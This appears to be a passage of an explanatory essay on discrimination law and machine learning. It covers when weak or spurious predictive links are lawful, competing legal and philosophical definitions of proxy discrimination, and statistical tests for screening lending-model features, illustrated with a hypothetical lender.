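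Her reading of the Virginia Military Institute case is hard to rebut, because the Court in that case ruled for a minority of women whom the generalisation did not fit. The majority in B.P.J. has a practical point that exceptions could be endless, but it applies less strongly to a group defined by a documented course of treatment than to individual athletes who claim to be unusually slow.

The disagreement matters for models because an analyst can often find such a group. Suppose the state agency scored applicants by sex, and its own records showed that sex predicted nothing among people with ten years of payment history. Under Sotomayor's test, the agency would have to explain why it did not exempt them, while under the majority's it could reply that the group was small. Nobody yet knows how large the group must be before that reply fails. The majority also stressed that sport differs from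 jobs and education, where the government must often ignore sex altogether.

### How weak a link can survive

Most features receive only rational-basis review, under which the link can be far weaker than Oklahoma's. A 2011 Florida law based at least half of each teacher's evaluation on growth in students' test scores. The trial court's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* describes the state's value-added model as designed to separate a teacher's contribution from factors unique to the students and the school. But many teachers taught subjects or age groups that the state did not test. Midpage's case summary, *Cook v. Stewart*, reports that districts scored some of these teachers on their students' results in subjects that other people taught. They scored others, whose own students did not take the test, on schoolwide results.

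Seven teachers sued. The *Brief of Education Law and Educational Measurement Professors as Amici Curiae* (2014) supported them, arguing that these uses contradict the purpose of a value-added model. If the model isolates what the mathematics teacher contributed, the result does not measure the art teacher.

The trial judge, Mark Walker, wrote that he would struggle to find anyone who thought the system fair to teachers of untested subjects (Education Week, 2014). He upheld it anyway, because he had to decide only whether it was rational. In Cook v. Bennett (2015), the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit agreed. It accepted that the model might be "a poor one" for improving teaching (quoted in Education Week, 2015), but thought officials could still rationally expect some benefit. They could have believed that a good teacher raises results throughout a school, and that the model would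 capture this effect even though nobody had designed it to. Florida had by then amended the law.

Teachers elsewhere had little more success with this argument. A federal judge in Tennessee found problems with a similar system but let the state use it to award bonuses (Sawchuk, 2016, *Teacher-Evaluation Lawsuit in Tennessee Nixed by Federal Judge*). In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), a judge rejected an equal-protection claim against another value-added system. On a related claim, he reasoned that a government may use blunt tools that achieve only marginal results.

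The Houston teachers got further by arguing that they could not verify their scores than by arguing that the scores meant little. The company that produced the scores kept its formulas secret, so teachers could not check whether their own scores were correct. The judge held that this might violate their right to fair procedures and let the claim proceed. The parties later settled.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

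Machine-learning researchers are stricter than these courts about weak links, and often say that a model should not use "spurious" features. In statistics, a correlation between two things is spurious if neither causes the other and it arises from coincidence or from a third factor that affects both. For example, if jobs in North are insecure, living there may be correlated with default without causing it.

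Such correlations can be dangerous when conditions change. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) describes neural networks trained on X-rays from hospitals with very different rates of pneumonia. A network could tell almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from, which by itself helps predict whether the patient has pneumonia. That information is useless at a new hospital, and a model trained on the combined data did worse on images from elsewhere. The drop is consistent with the model having relied on the hospital but does not prove it.

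A stable correlation can also mislead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a system that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because doctors usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that used the system's predictions to send low-risk patients home would have denied asthmatics that care.

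*The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveys how researchers use the word "spurious" and finds that many have moved away from the statistical definition. Some call a correlation spurious if it is irrelevant to the task, others if it fails to hold in new data, if a human doing the same task would not use it, or if it causes harm. A statistician who collected more data could settle only whether a correlation is spurious in the second sense.

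Whether the lender's postal area is a spurious feature depends on the definition. It is spurious in the classical sense if job insecurity explains the defaults. If spurious means failing on new data, it is not spurious as long as next year's borrowers from North default just as often. It is also not spurious by the human standard, because loan officers used addresses for decades, which is how redlining worked. That history is a good reason not to treat human practice as a test of legitimacy. In the fourth sense, the feature is spurious if refusing applicants from North harms members of G, however well it predicts. An engineer who reports removing "spurious features" could be using any of these definitions, and a court would need to know which one.

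### Predicting the wrong outcome

A model can also predict its target well when the target is the wrong one. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examines a commercial tool that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to help the people with the greatest medical need, but the tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost. It did not receive the patient's race.

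The score predicted cost fairly by a common standard, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same amount. But among patients at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so a low predicted cost could reflect either good health or poor access. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

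They then trained models on the same data, with the same list of permitted features but different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

Testing the tool's accuracy against its own target would never have exposed this problem, because the target was cost, which the tool predicted well. The arrests in Craig, used as a measure of drunk driving, have the same weakness. The lender's default records may have it too. If the lender charged borrowers from North higher interest in the past, the higher payments may have caused some of their defaults, and North would look riskier in the file than it would be on equal terms.

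### Objections about truth and objections about fairness

We can sort these objections by asking which would disappear if the decision-maker had unlimited, perfectly measured data. Better records would show whether young men really drive drunk more often, whether a correlation holds at a new hospital, and whether a patient with low costs is healthy. These are objections about truth, which apply when the link is false or unstable, or when it connects the feature to the wrong outcome. Even here, data cannot determine which outcome to aim for. A hospital has to decide for itself to prioritize patients by need rather than expense.

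The objection in Manhart would remain even if the mortality tables were perfect. They would still show that women live longer on average, and the department would still be charging individual women based on an average that many of them do not match. The objection is about fairness, since the link between sex and lifespan is real but the law forbids acting on it. B.P.J. raises questions of both fact and fairness. Whether girls like her have an athletic advantage is a question of fact, but the Justices disagreed about whether the answer should matter.

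How much accuracy counts therefore depends on which law applies. The Florida teachers lost even though their scores had almost no link to their work, and the Los Angeles department lost despite a real link. Evidence of accuracy matters most between these extremes, when the government distinguishes by sex and faces intermediate scrutiny. Regulation B bars the private lender from using sex or race, however well they predict default, and its limit on using the postal area depends on the lender's intention, not on accuracy.

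## When is a permitted feature a proxy for a forbidden one?

Critics of the lender's model object to its use of postal area only because they see the area as a proxy for membership of G. But people use the word "proxy" for several different relationships, and the same model can discriminate by proxy under one definition and not under another.

Two new sets of repayment rates for the same 1,000 applicants show how this happens. In case 1, repayment depends only on the group. Members of G repay 80% of the time and everyone else 90%. In case 2, repayment depends only on the area. People in North repay 85% of the time and people in South 90%.

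| Repayment rate | Case 1: in G | Case 1: not in G | Case 1: everyone | Case 2: in G | Case 2: not in G | Case 2: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80% | 90% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| South | 80% | 90% | 89.3% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both areas | 80% | 90% | 88% | 86.3% | 89.1% | 88.5% |

In case 1, North looks riskier only because half of its applicants belong to G. In case 2, G looks riskier only because most of its members live in North. Suppose a bad loan now costs seven times as much as a lost good customer, so the lender wants at least a 7/8 (87.5%) chance of repayment. A model that uses only the area will reject applicants from North and approve those from South in both cases. Because it rejects the same people either way, including 75% of G, nobody could tell from its code or decisions which case it came from.

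### Correlation

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz 2022) sorts competing definitions by the relationships they require between a feature, a protected attribute and a model's output. The two basic relationships are proxy capacity (how well the feature reveals the attribute) and proxy use (the model's reliance on the feature). Some definitions also require that the model lack access to the attribute itself, or that its outputs correlate with the attribute. Others depend on why the model uses the feature, for instance whether it does so because the feature reveals the attribute. Tschantz finds no set of these relationships that is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. He thinks that the more of them hold, and the more strongly, the more reason there is to use the term.

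On the simplest account, which requires only capacity, a feature is a proxy for an attribute if the two are correlated. An analyst can check this from a table of who lives where, without any theory about causes or motives. In the lender's table, the correlation between living in North and belonging to G is 0.49, where 0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect match. The calculation doesn't use repayment, so the answer is the same in both cases.

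Tschantz's counterexample is a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The allele is more common in some racial groups than in others, so the test result correlates with race. But the result predicts sickle-cell anaemia because the allele causes the disease, and it would be odd to call a model's use of it for that prediction discrimination by race.

Correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a feature whose correlation with a protected attribute is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. If a company markets a hiring tool worldwide but most of its users are in Atlanta, it isn't obvious which correlation to use. A feature's predictive value also depends on what other features are known. For example, the language someone speaks at home is much better evidence of whether they are an immigrant once we know which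 country they live in. An auditor who can choose both the population and the other features could find capacity in almost any feature.

Courts have not settled how closely a feature must match race to count as a proxy for it. In Rice v. Cayetano (2000), the Supreme Court held that Hawaii had used ancestry as a proxy for race by letting only descendants of the islands' inhabitants in 1778 vote for the trustees of a state agency. Hawaii had argued that ancestry and race did not coincide, since a Polynesian with no ancestor in the islands in 1778 could not vote and a white person with one distant Hawaiian ancestor could. The Court said that a classification can be racial without covering everyone of that race. Yet in Students for Fair Admissions, Justice Thomas described laws that helped freed slaves after the Civil War as race-neutral because not all Black Americans had been slaves. *The Algorithmic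 Racial Proxy* concludes from cases like these that no formal property makes a feature a racial proxy. It argues that judges make a political choice and present it as obvious, and that programmers now do the same when they decide which columns to delete.

### Predicting through the protected attribute

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) offers a narrower definition. A practice that harms a protected group is proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes "at least in part" from its unequal effect. For a predictive model, this means that the feature predicts the outcome because it carries information about the protected attribute. An analyst can test this by controlling for the attribute, which means comparing people who share it. The sickle-cell test is not a proxy for race under this definition, because it still predicts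 the disease among people of the same race.

Their main example is a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns to give African Americans better access to genetic tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Its members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. Membership would not predict claims among people with the same genetic risk, so it is a proxy for genetic information. It is probably not a proxy for race, even if African Americans bear most of the extra cost, because it would predict claims just as well among people of the same race.

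This account separates the lender's two cases. In case 1, members of G repay 80% of the time and everyone else 90%, whichever area they live in. The area therefore predicts nothing once we know the group, so it is a proxy. In case 2, repayment rates differ between the areas by five percentage points even within each group, so the area is not a proxy.

The analyst could also train the model twice, once with group membership and once without it, and compare how much weight each version gives to the area. When the model receives group membership, the difference that area makes falls from 4.3 points to zero in case 1 but stays at five points in case 2. Tschantz warns that this comparison can mislead when two features predict equally well. Some training methods split the weight evenly between them, so each looks like a proxy for the other, and only knowledge of the subject can show which one is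 the proxy. The lender would also need a lot of data. With 1,000 past borrowers of the same make-up, a standard significance test would detect the gap in case 2 less than half the time.

The strongest counterexample to Prince and Schwarcz's account is what the legal scholar Hellman calls unintentional redlining in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025). A bank's algorithm is not given borrowers' race, but it learns to predict repayment from zip codes, and Black and Latino borrowers lose access to loans. Many people would call zip code a proxy for race here, even though it also reflects wealth and income and so would still predict repayment among people of the same race. Hellman concludes that the account misses this example.

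Hellman reads them as requiring that a feature predict only through the protected attribute, which is stricter than their "at least in part". Suppose that controlling for race reduced the difference between two zip codes from five points to three. The zip code would not be a proxy on Hellman's reading, but it would partly be one on their own wording. Real zip codes are probably like this, so her example is less damaging than it looks. Her objection holds in full only when the area itself accounts for all of the difference, as in case 2.

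Their account also depends on what else the decision-maker has measured. Some protected attributes, such as the gene for Huntington's disease, cause the outcome directly. If the law bars an insurer from using the gene, its model will always predict better by using stand-ins, such as visits to a website for patients. Other attributes predict something that is hard to measure. Sex, for example, predicts how carefully young people drive. If insurers put sensors in cars, they can measure the driving itself, and their models gain less from features that reveal the driver's sex. Sometimes the decision-maker could get the missing feature but hasn't. If a job requires height, a model might infer applicants' sex from the programmes they watch, but that wouldn't improve its predictions once it had their heights.

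The repayment gap in case 1 could have any of these explanations. If members of G repay less often only because they earn less, then once a lender added income to its model, neither group nor area would improve the predictions further. Area would be a proxy only while the model left out income.

### Influence on the output

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* defines proxy use by two conditions. Some quantity in the program must be strongly associated with the protected attribute, and changing that quantity must be able to change the output. The second condition is needed because a correlated feature does no harm if the model ignores it. The quantity may be an input or a value the program computes from its inputs.

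This definition can distinguish models whose decisions look alike. In one example, a bank serves two mainly white zip codes and two mainly Black ones. If it approves applicants from one of each, it uses zip code but not race. A second bank approves applicants from the white zip codes and masks this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Both examples assume that approvals are uncorrelated with race. But the second bank's program has a step that sorts applicants by whether their zip code is mainly white or mainly Black, and the program's output depends on that step.

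To find such a step, an analyst has to read the code. The paper proves that no definition based only on how outputs depend on inputs can meet four reasonable requirements:

- A model whose output depends on the protected attribute itself uses that attribute.
- If a model uses the attribute, it still does so after someone replaces one of its inputs with a perfect prediction of that input.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
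- A model whose inputs carry no information about the attribute does not use it.

A small example shows the conflict. Suppose a model receives membership of G (1 or 0) and a second input that always equals it, and subtracts one from the other. Changing membership alone would change the output, so the model uses G. If we replace membership with another copy of the second input, the second requirement implies that the model still uses G. But its output is now zero for every input, so the last two requirements imply that it doesn't use G. The paper avoids the contradiction by examining the program's steps, which include the subtraction even though it has no effect.

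The definition also requires the feature and the attribute to predict each other. Without this condition, a model's inputs taken together would count as a proxy for almost any attribute, because they reveal so much. The paper measures the association between a feature X and an attribute Z as 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X,Z). Here H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know Z, and H(X,Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The result is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

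For the lender, the association between area and group is 0.11. The paper measures influence as the probability that the decision changes when an applicant's area is swapped for that of another applicant chosen at random. Here that probability is 0.42. Each figure is the same in case 1 and case 2, and whether the two figures amount to proxy use depends on the cut-offs the analyst chooses.

Requiring a two-way association can give a low score to a feature that reliably identifies members of a protected group. Take Hellman's simpler version of the insurance example, in which the Facebook group is a support group for people with a genetic disease. Suppose that 100 of the insurer's 10,000 customers carry the gene, and that ten of them, and nobody else, belong to the group. Every member carries the gene, but few carriers are members, so the association is only 0.08. The lender's area has a higher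 association, even though it is a much worse guide to who belongs to G.

The definition can also include too much. Tschantz describes a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, where a model uses a member's locker room to predict which exit they will leave by. Locker room and sex closely predict each other, and the locker room influences the output, but the locker room predicts the exit because of where it is in the building. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* separates proxy use from proxy discrimination. Its algorithm finds the proxy uses, and a human judge decides which are acceptable, but the judge still needs a reason for objecting to one and not another.

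### Past discrimination

For some philosophers and lawyers, the main question is why so many members of G live in North, which neither correlation nor influence explains. Hellman proposed, and then criticised, an account on which a feature is a proxy if it is correlated with a protected attribute because of a history of discrimination or injustice. This account handles unintentional redlining well, because past discrimination in housing and lending helps explain why zip codes are correlated with race in the United States.

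The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson has a similar view, which Hellman discusses. She holds that a feature is a proxy when discrimination against the protected group began the chain of causes that explains why using the feature picks out the people it does. The feature doesn't have to correlate with group membership today. Suppose that banks once refused to lend in North because members of G lived there, that the area never recovered, and that the group has since spread evenly across both areas. Refusing North would now affect G no more than anyone else. Unlike Hellman's earlier account, Johnson's could still count the area as a proxy, because the old discrimination explains why the model picks out people from North.

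The patients' support group is a problem for both versions. People with a genetic disease would want to meet others with it even in a society that had never treated them badly. If discrimination does not explain who joins, then under both versions membership is not a proxy for genetic information, even though an insurer that used it would obviously be getting around the law.

### Intention

American constitutional law takes a different approach. In Hellman's restatement of Feeney, the ruling on job preferences for veterans, a feature is a proxy only if someone chose it because it correlates with the protected attribute. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about age in Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins (1993), in which a company had fired an employee shortly before he qualified for a pension. The Court held that years of service are distinct from age, even though the two are correlated. It added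 that the case would be different if an employer targeted people with a particular pension status because it assumed they were older.

This account fits deliberate redlining. It also explains why we blame the banks that practised it more than a bank that found a pattern in its data by accident. But on this view, neither the support group nor unintentional redlining involves a proxy. Machine learning would almost never produce a proxy either, because an algorithm has no purpose beyond reducing its errors.

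It is also unclear whether a bad intention is enough by itself to make a feature a proxy. A lender that wanted to exclude G, and wrongly believed that most of G's members lived in South, might refuse everyone in South. Most of the people it hurt would then be outside G. Tschantz remarks that if a belief in a correlation is sufficient, bigots can "think proxies into existence".

Legal scholars disagree about whether the Constitution forbids a university to prefer applicants whose parents did not go to college if its aim is to admit more Black and Latino students. In July 2025 the US Attorney General, Pam Bondi, told federal agencies that neutral criteria that function as proxies break the law if an institution designs or applies them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by race.

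### What each account needs to know

The accounts disagree about the lender, and they also call for different evidence.

| Account | Case 1 | Case 2 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Proxy | Proxy | Who belongs to G in each area |
| Predicting through the attribute (Prince and Schwarcz) | Proxy | Not a proxy | Repayment by area within each group |
| Association and influence (*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*) | Depends on the cut-offs | Same as case 1 | Who belongs to G, and the model's code |
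| Past discrimination | Proxy if discrimination explains who lives in North | Same as case 1 | The history of housing in the two areas |
| Intention | Proxy if the lender chose the area in order to exclude G | Same as case 1 | Emails, design documents and testimony |

Only one of the five accounts requires examining the model. An engineer who shows that the output changes with the area has shown proxy use, but most of the accounts already assume proxy use and disagree about other things.

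### Why the definition depends on its purpose

Hellman argues that we can't choose between these accounts by asking which one describes proxies correctly, because people use the word in all of these ways and no fact settles which use is right. She thinks that when an example strikes us as involving a proxy, we are usually judging that the law should treat the use of this feature as if it were the use of the protected attribute. She proposes that we define a proxy as a feature whose use the law should treat this way. Someone who used a proxy would then have to meet the same heavy burden of justification as someone who used race or sex openly, but calling the feature a proxy would not in itself make its use wrong.

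She compares proxies for discrimination with proxy voters. If Sarah can't attend her club's meeting, she may authorise Paul to vote as her proxy. A club could instead let its president pick someone to cast Sarah's vote. This person would be her proxy under the rules, but if the point of voting is to let people decide for themselves, the club has no good reason to treat that vote as hers. Just as who should count as a proxy voter depends on what voting is for, a definition of proxies for discrimination depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects certain traits.

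Hellman distinguishes two views of what discrimination is. On the first, racial discrimination means taking race as one's reason for acting. On the second, which Hellman holds, it means that race caused the worse treatment. Suppose that Jack has to choose between Jane, who is white, and Jamal, who is Black. He sincerely rejects race as a consideration, but without realising it he judges Jamal less qualified because of his race. Jack has discriminated only on the second view. The first view is compatible only with the intention account, because an algorithm has no reasons of its own. The second is compatible with all the accounts and excludes only features that have no causal connection to the protected attribute.

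To decide which features count as proxies, we need to know why traits such as race and sex are protected. Hellman argues that treating people differently because of these traits is especially likely to express contempt. On this view, a feature is a proxy if using it expresses similar contempt. Marking down job applicants who graduated from Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same contempt as marking down women. A university's preference for students whose parents did not go to college does not demean anyone in the way that a racial preference might, so it isn't a proxy for race even if the university adopted it to increase diversity. Zip codes are a less clear case, but Hellman thinks they are plausibly a proxy for race in lending, because the public associates refusing loans by neighbourhood with race.

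Prince and Schwarcz argue that a law forbidding the use of a trait that does predict the outcome is mainly meant to protect people from certain results, such as losing insurance because of a genetic test. A model that produces the same results through a proxy defeats that purpose, whatever message this sends. Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, whose 1997 article Tschantz discusses, think that such laws exist partly because the open use of race or sex reinforces negative attitudes. A proxy that nobody has noticed does not have this effect, so they hesitate to condemn it.

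Hellman is persuasive that the definition of a proxy has to follow from a purpose, but the purpose she chooses fits machine learning badly. Hundreds of weakly correlated features can together reveal a person's race, yet may mean nothing to anyone who reads the list. Using them would express no contempt that an applicant could recognise, so on her account they would apparently not be a proxy, even though a lender could use them to treat people exactly as if it had recorded their race. Prince and Schwarcz's account would count them as a proxy, provided they predicted repayment by revealing race.

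All of these definitions assume that we can separate a protected attribute from its proxies, but some scholars deny this for race. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* recalls Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India who applied for US citizenship when the law reserved it for white people and people of African descent. A court of appeals asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu" born in Punjab was white. Caste, religion and birthplace were helping to decide what race he was, so it is misleading to treat them as evidence of a race he already had. Hellman's approach makes this less of a problem in practice. If an employer refuses to hire anyone who uses a wheelchair, the law should treat the refusal the same way whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or a part of it.

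### A two-step test for European law

Weerts and colleagues define proxies for one specific legal purpose, which is to identify direct discrimination under European Union law. The law forbids treating someone less favourably on grounds of a protected characteristic. Unlike the American law of disparate treatment, it does not require intention, and it generally gives the decision-maker no chance to justify the treatment. Under their framework, a claimant must first show proxy capacity, which is an "inextricable link" between the feature and the characteristic, and then proxy use, which means that the feature led to worse treatment.

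To count as a proxy, a permitted feature must have a much tighter link to the forbidden one than a correlation. British courts ask whether everyone who loses out under the criterion has the protected characteristic. In the standard example, James v Eastleigh Borough Council (1990), a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age did not, so everyone who lost out was a man. It did not matter that older men got in free.

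The EU's Court of Justice is somewhat more flexible. In WABE, a 2021 case, it held that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief could be direct discrimination, because some religions require followers to wear items such as headscarves. The ban would also affect people who are not religious, such as someone wearing a large political badge. Weerts and colleagues suggest that most of these decisions can be explained by whether the criterion would have applied to the person but for the protected characteristic. For example, a man of 62 would have had free entry but for his sex.

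Such links can involve several features at once. If a boys' school began to admit girls in a certain year, having attended it is weak evidence of a person's sex, but having attended it and being over a certain age may be enough to determine it. Overall statistics can also hide links. In the Adult census data, the association between sex and a person's relationship to the head of their household is only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, but of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands, all but one are men. All 23 people from Laos in the same data are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that this link would satisfy a court. The sample is tiny, and the Court of Justice has refused to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth.

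At the second step, the feature must have had a significant influence on the result, rather than just being part of the background. In one British case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended, and she argued that she would not have been dismissed if she had been a man. The tribunal rejected her claim of direct sex discrimination because the manager dismissed her over the end of the relationship.

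The lender's model meets the second condition, since the area decides every application. It would probably fail the first in both cases, because half of the people it refuses are outside G. An applicant would then have to claim indirect discrimination, which lets the lender try to justify its policy. But a model that fails this test could still be directly discriminatory. Weerts and colleagues designed the test to identify the clearest violations, and EU law also recognises direct discrimination that arises from a decision-maker's conscious or unconscious bias. British and European courts have no settled test for this kind of discrimination that an engineer could apply to a model.

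## How can a feature be screened before a model uses it?

Lenders have to choose a model's features before they train it, even though courts haven't settled what a proxy is. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how American lenders make this choice. Reviewers first go through the candidate variables, removing protected attributes and considering whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Analysts then look for variables that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis". A former regulator described red, yellow and green lists. Models may not use red variables, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit.

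Regulators have never said how strong a correlation is too strong. One lawyer complained of "no concrete, crispy, guidance", and practice varies widely between firms. The correlation between living in North and belonging to G is 0.49, and this procedure has no rule for deciding whether that makes the postal area red or yellow. Two proposals from 2026 would replace the analyst's judgement with a formula and a threshold.

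### A ceiling on information

Swisher wants the law to presume that a model discriminates if its classifications carry too much information about a protected attribute. The measure is mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another:

Mutual information = Σ P(a, d) × log₂( P(a, d) / [P(a) × P(d)] )

Here a is a person's group, d is the model's decision, and P(a, d) is the share of all people who belong to group a and receive decision d. The sum covers every combination of group and decision. If group and decision are unrelated, P(a, d) equals P(a) × P(d), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

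In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. Its recommendations carry about 0.278 bits of information about race. As an illustration, Swisher suggests a ceiling of either 0.1 bits or 10% of the total uncertainty about the attribute.

The lender's model refuses everyone in North, so its decisions carry exactly as much information about G as the postal area does. The four combinations of group and decision contribute 0.198, −0.074, −0.102 and 0.140, which add up to 0.16 bits. The uncertainty about G is 0.72 bits, so the decisions remove 22% of it. The model exceeds both ceilings, so under Swisher's scheme the lender would have to show a compelling interest in using it and prove that no less discriminatory design would achieve the same aim, a test close to strict scrutiny.

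The percentage ceiling is better than the ceiling in bits. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, the total uncertainty about membership is only 0.08 bits. A model that refused every member of that group and nobody else would remove 100% of that uncertainty and still stay under the 0.1-bit ceiling.

With Swisher's test, challengers don't have to work out which of a model's hundred features causes a disparity. But the test doesn't account for repayment, so it gives the same result in case 1, where repayment depends on the group, and case 2, where it depends on the area. The test also measures a finished model's output. To screen features before training, an analyst can apply the same formula to each feature in turn, as Weerts and colleagues did with the Adult census data.

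### A threshold for the most revealing value

Mutual information is an average over everyone, so it can be low even if a feature reveals a few people's group with certainty. Suppose ten of the lender's 1,000 applicants list the same social club on their forms, and all ten belong to G.

| | Living in North | Listing the club |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 | 10 |
| Share in G | 50% | 100% |
| Information about G | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |

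A model that refused these ten people and approved everyone else would pass Swisher's test easily, although everyone it refused belonged to G. It would also satisfy the four-fifths rule, a guideline from employment law that Swisher takes as a precedent. Under that rule, a success rate below 80% of the most successful group's is evidence of disparate impact. Here G's rate is 95% and the other group's is 100%.

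Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, looks for the most revealing value instead. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The test divides a feature into regions, such as the separate categories of an occupation variable or ten equal slices of the range of incomes. It flags the feature if the group's share of any region R reaches a threshold T:

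max P(G | R) ≥ T

A single threshold for every group would be unfair to small groups. Sharma explains this with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more common a value is among members of the group than among everyone else. In the lender's example, 75% of G lives in North, compared with 18.75% of other applicants, so the Bayes factor is 4. Before we know an applicant's area, the odds that they belong to G are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Multiplying these by 4 gives even odds (1) for an applicant in North.

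Suppose a lender flagged any feature value for which at least 95% of the people with that value belonged to a particular group. If the group makes up half the population, a value is flagged when its Bayes factor for membership is at least 19. If the group makes up 3%, the threshold is about 614, so a value could be very strong evidence of membership and still pass. If the group makes up 80%, the threshold is only 4.75.

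Sharma therefore fixes the Bayes factor, B, and lets the threshold vary with the group's share of the population, π:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B at 19 and π at 0.2, the threshold for G is 0.826. North is well below it at 0.5. All ten club members belong to G, but this could be partly chance, so Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with a cautious lower estimate of the share. That estimate is about 0.829, so the test only just flags the club. It would not have flagged a club of nine, all in G. The number of people who hold a rare value therefore limits how well it can be screened, whichever measure the lender prefers.

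### How well the test works

Sharma first tried the test on artificial data with 10,000 records, 20% of them in the protected group. This table shows average results for three features at the strongest setting, with Sharma's mutual information figures converted to bits.

| How the feature reveals membership | Sharma's statistic | Mutual information | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the feature | 0.95 | 0.45 bits | 0.65 |
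| Members are concentrated in one middle band | 0.91 | 0.21 bits | 0.02 |
| Members are concentrated in a value held by 1% of people | 0.92 | 0.02 bits | 0.19 |

The test flags all three. Correlation, which lenders commonly use, almost entirely misses the middle band, because membership neither rises nor falls overall as the feature increases. Mutual information detects the band but is very low for the rare value.

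The design of this comparison favours Sharma's test, because Sharma defined the strength of each artificial feature by how concentrated the group was in its most revealing region, which is what the test measures. The results show that the calculation works, but they can't show that the most revealing region is the right thing to measure.

On the Adult data, with B again at 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. It also flagged work in private households, a job held by only 242 people, 94% of them women. For Asian and Pacific Islander people, it flagged several countries of birth, including the Philippines, China, India and Vietnam. Mutual information ranked birth in the United States above all of these, although it is informative only because it makes membership in the group less likely.

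Some of the other flags are harder to interpret. The test flagged birth in the Dominican Republic as a proxy for the racial category "Other", although only about 20% of the 103 people born there were in that category. The category covers 0.8% of the data, so its threshold is under 14%. Because the test adjusts for group size, it can flag a value that is strong evidence of membership even when most people with that value are outside the group. A British court that required everyone harmed by a criterion to share the protected characteristic would not accept such a flag as proof of a proxy.

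Sharma also left out feature values shared by fewer than 30 people. Otherwise, birth in Laos and Cambodia would have been flagged. The same rule would have kept the lender's club from being flagged.

### Features that reveal membership only together

Testing features one at a time can miss a combination that reveals membership in G. Suppose the lender records two yes-or-no facts about each applicant. For half of G, only the first fact is true, and for the other half, only the second is. Among everyone else, both facts are true for half and neither is true for the rest. Each fact is then true of exactly half of G and half of the other applicants, so on its own it has a Bayes factor of 1 and carries no information about membership. But anyone who knows both facts can identify every member of G.

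Real combinations are rarely this simple. Weerts and colleagues note, for example, that location data can be precise enough to show which bathroom or place of worship someone visits. They suggest training a separate model to predict the protected attribute from a whole set of features. This should be the same type of model the lender plans to use, so that it can find the same kinds of patterns.

If such a model succeeds, the lender knows that the set reveals the attribute but not which combination does so. Searching for the combination can produce many false alarms. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 250 of them even if none revealed the attribute.

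Sharma acknowledges that features can pass individually and still reveal a person's group when combined. Sharma would leave this risk to disparate-impact testing, which compares a finished model's results between groups. That safeguard is weaker now that Regulation B no longer recognises disparate-impact claims.

### Guessing who belongs to the group

All of these calculations require knowing who belongs to G. In lending, an analyst can seldom compute mutual information from the model's training data, though Swisher writes that this is ordinarily possible. Black and colleagues found that lenders generally don't have borrowers' self-reported race, except for mortgages. Most estimate it from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

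BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has a given surname, which the US Census Bureau publishes for common names. It then adjusts this using the share of each racial group that lives in the person's area:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname belong to G, and that the population is divided between North and South in the same way as the lender's applicants. The estimated probability that an applicant with this surname belongs to G is then 73% in North and 17% in South. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This isn't quite true, since relatives often share a surname and live near one another.

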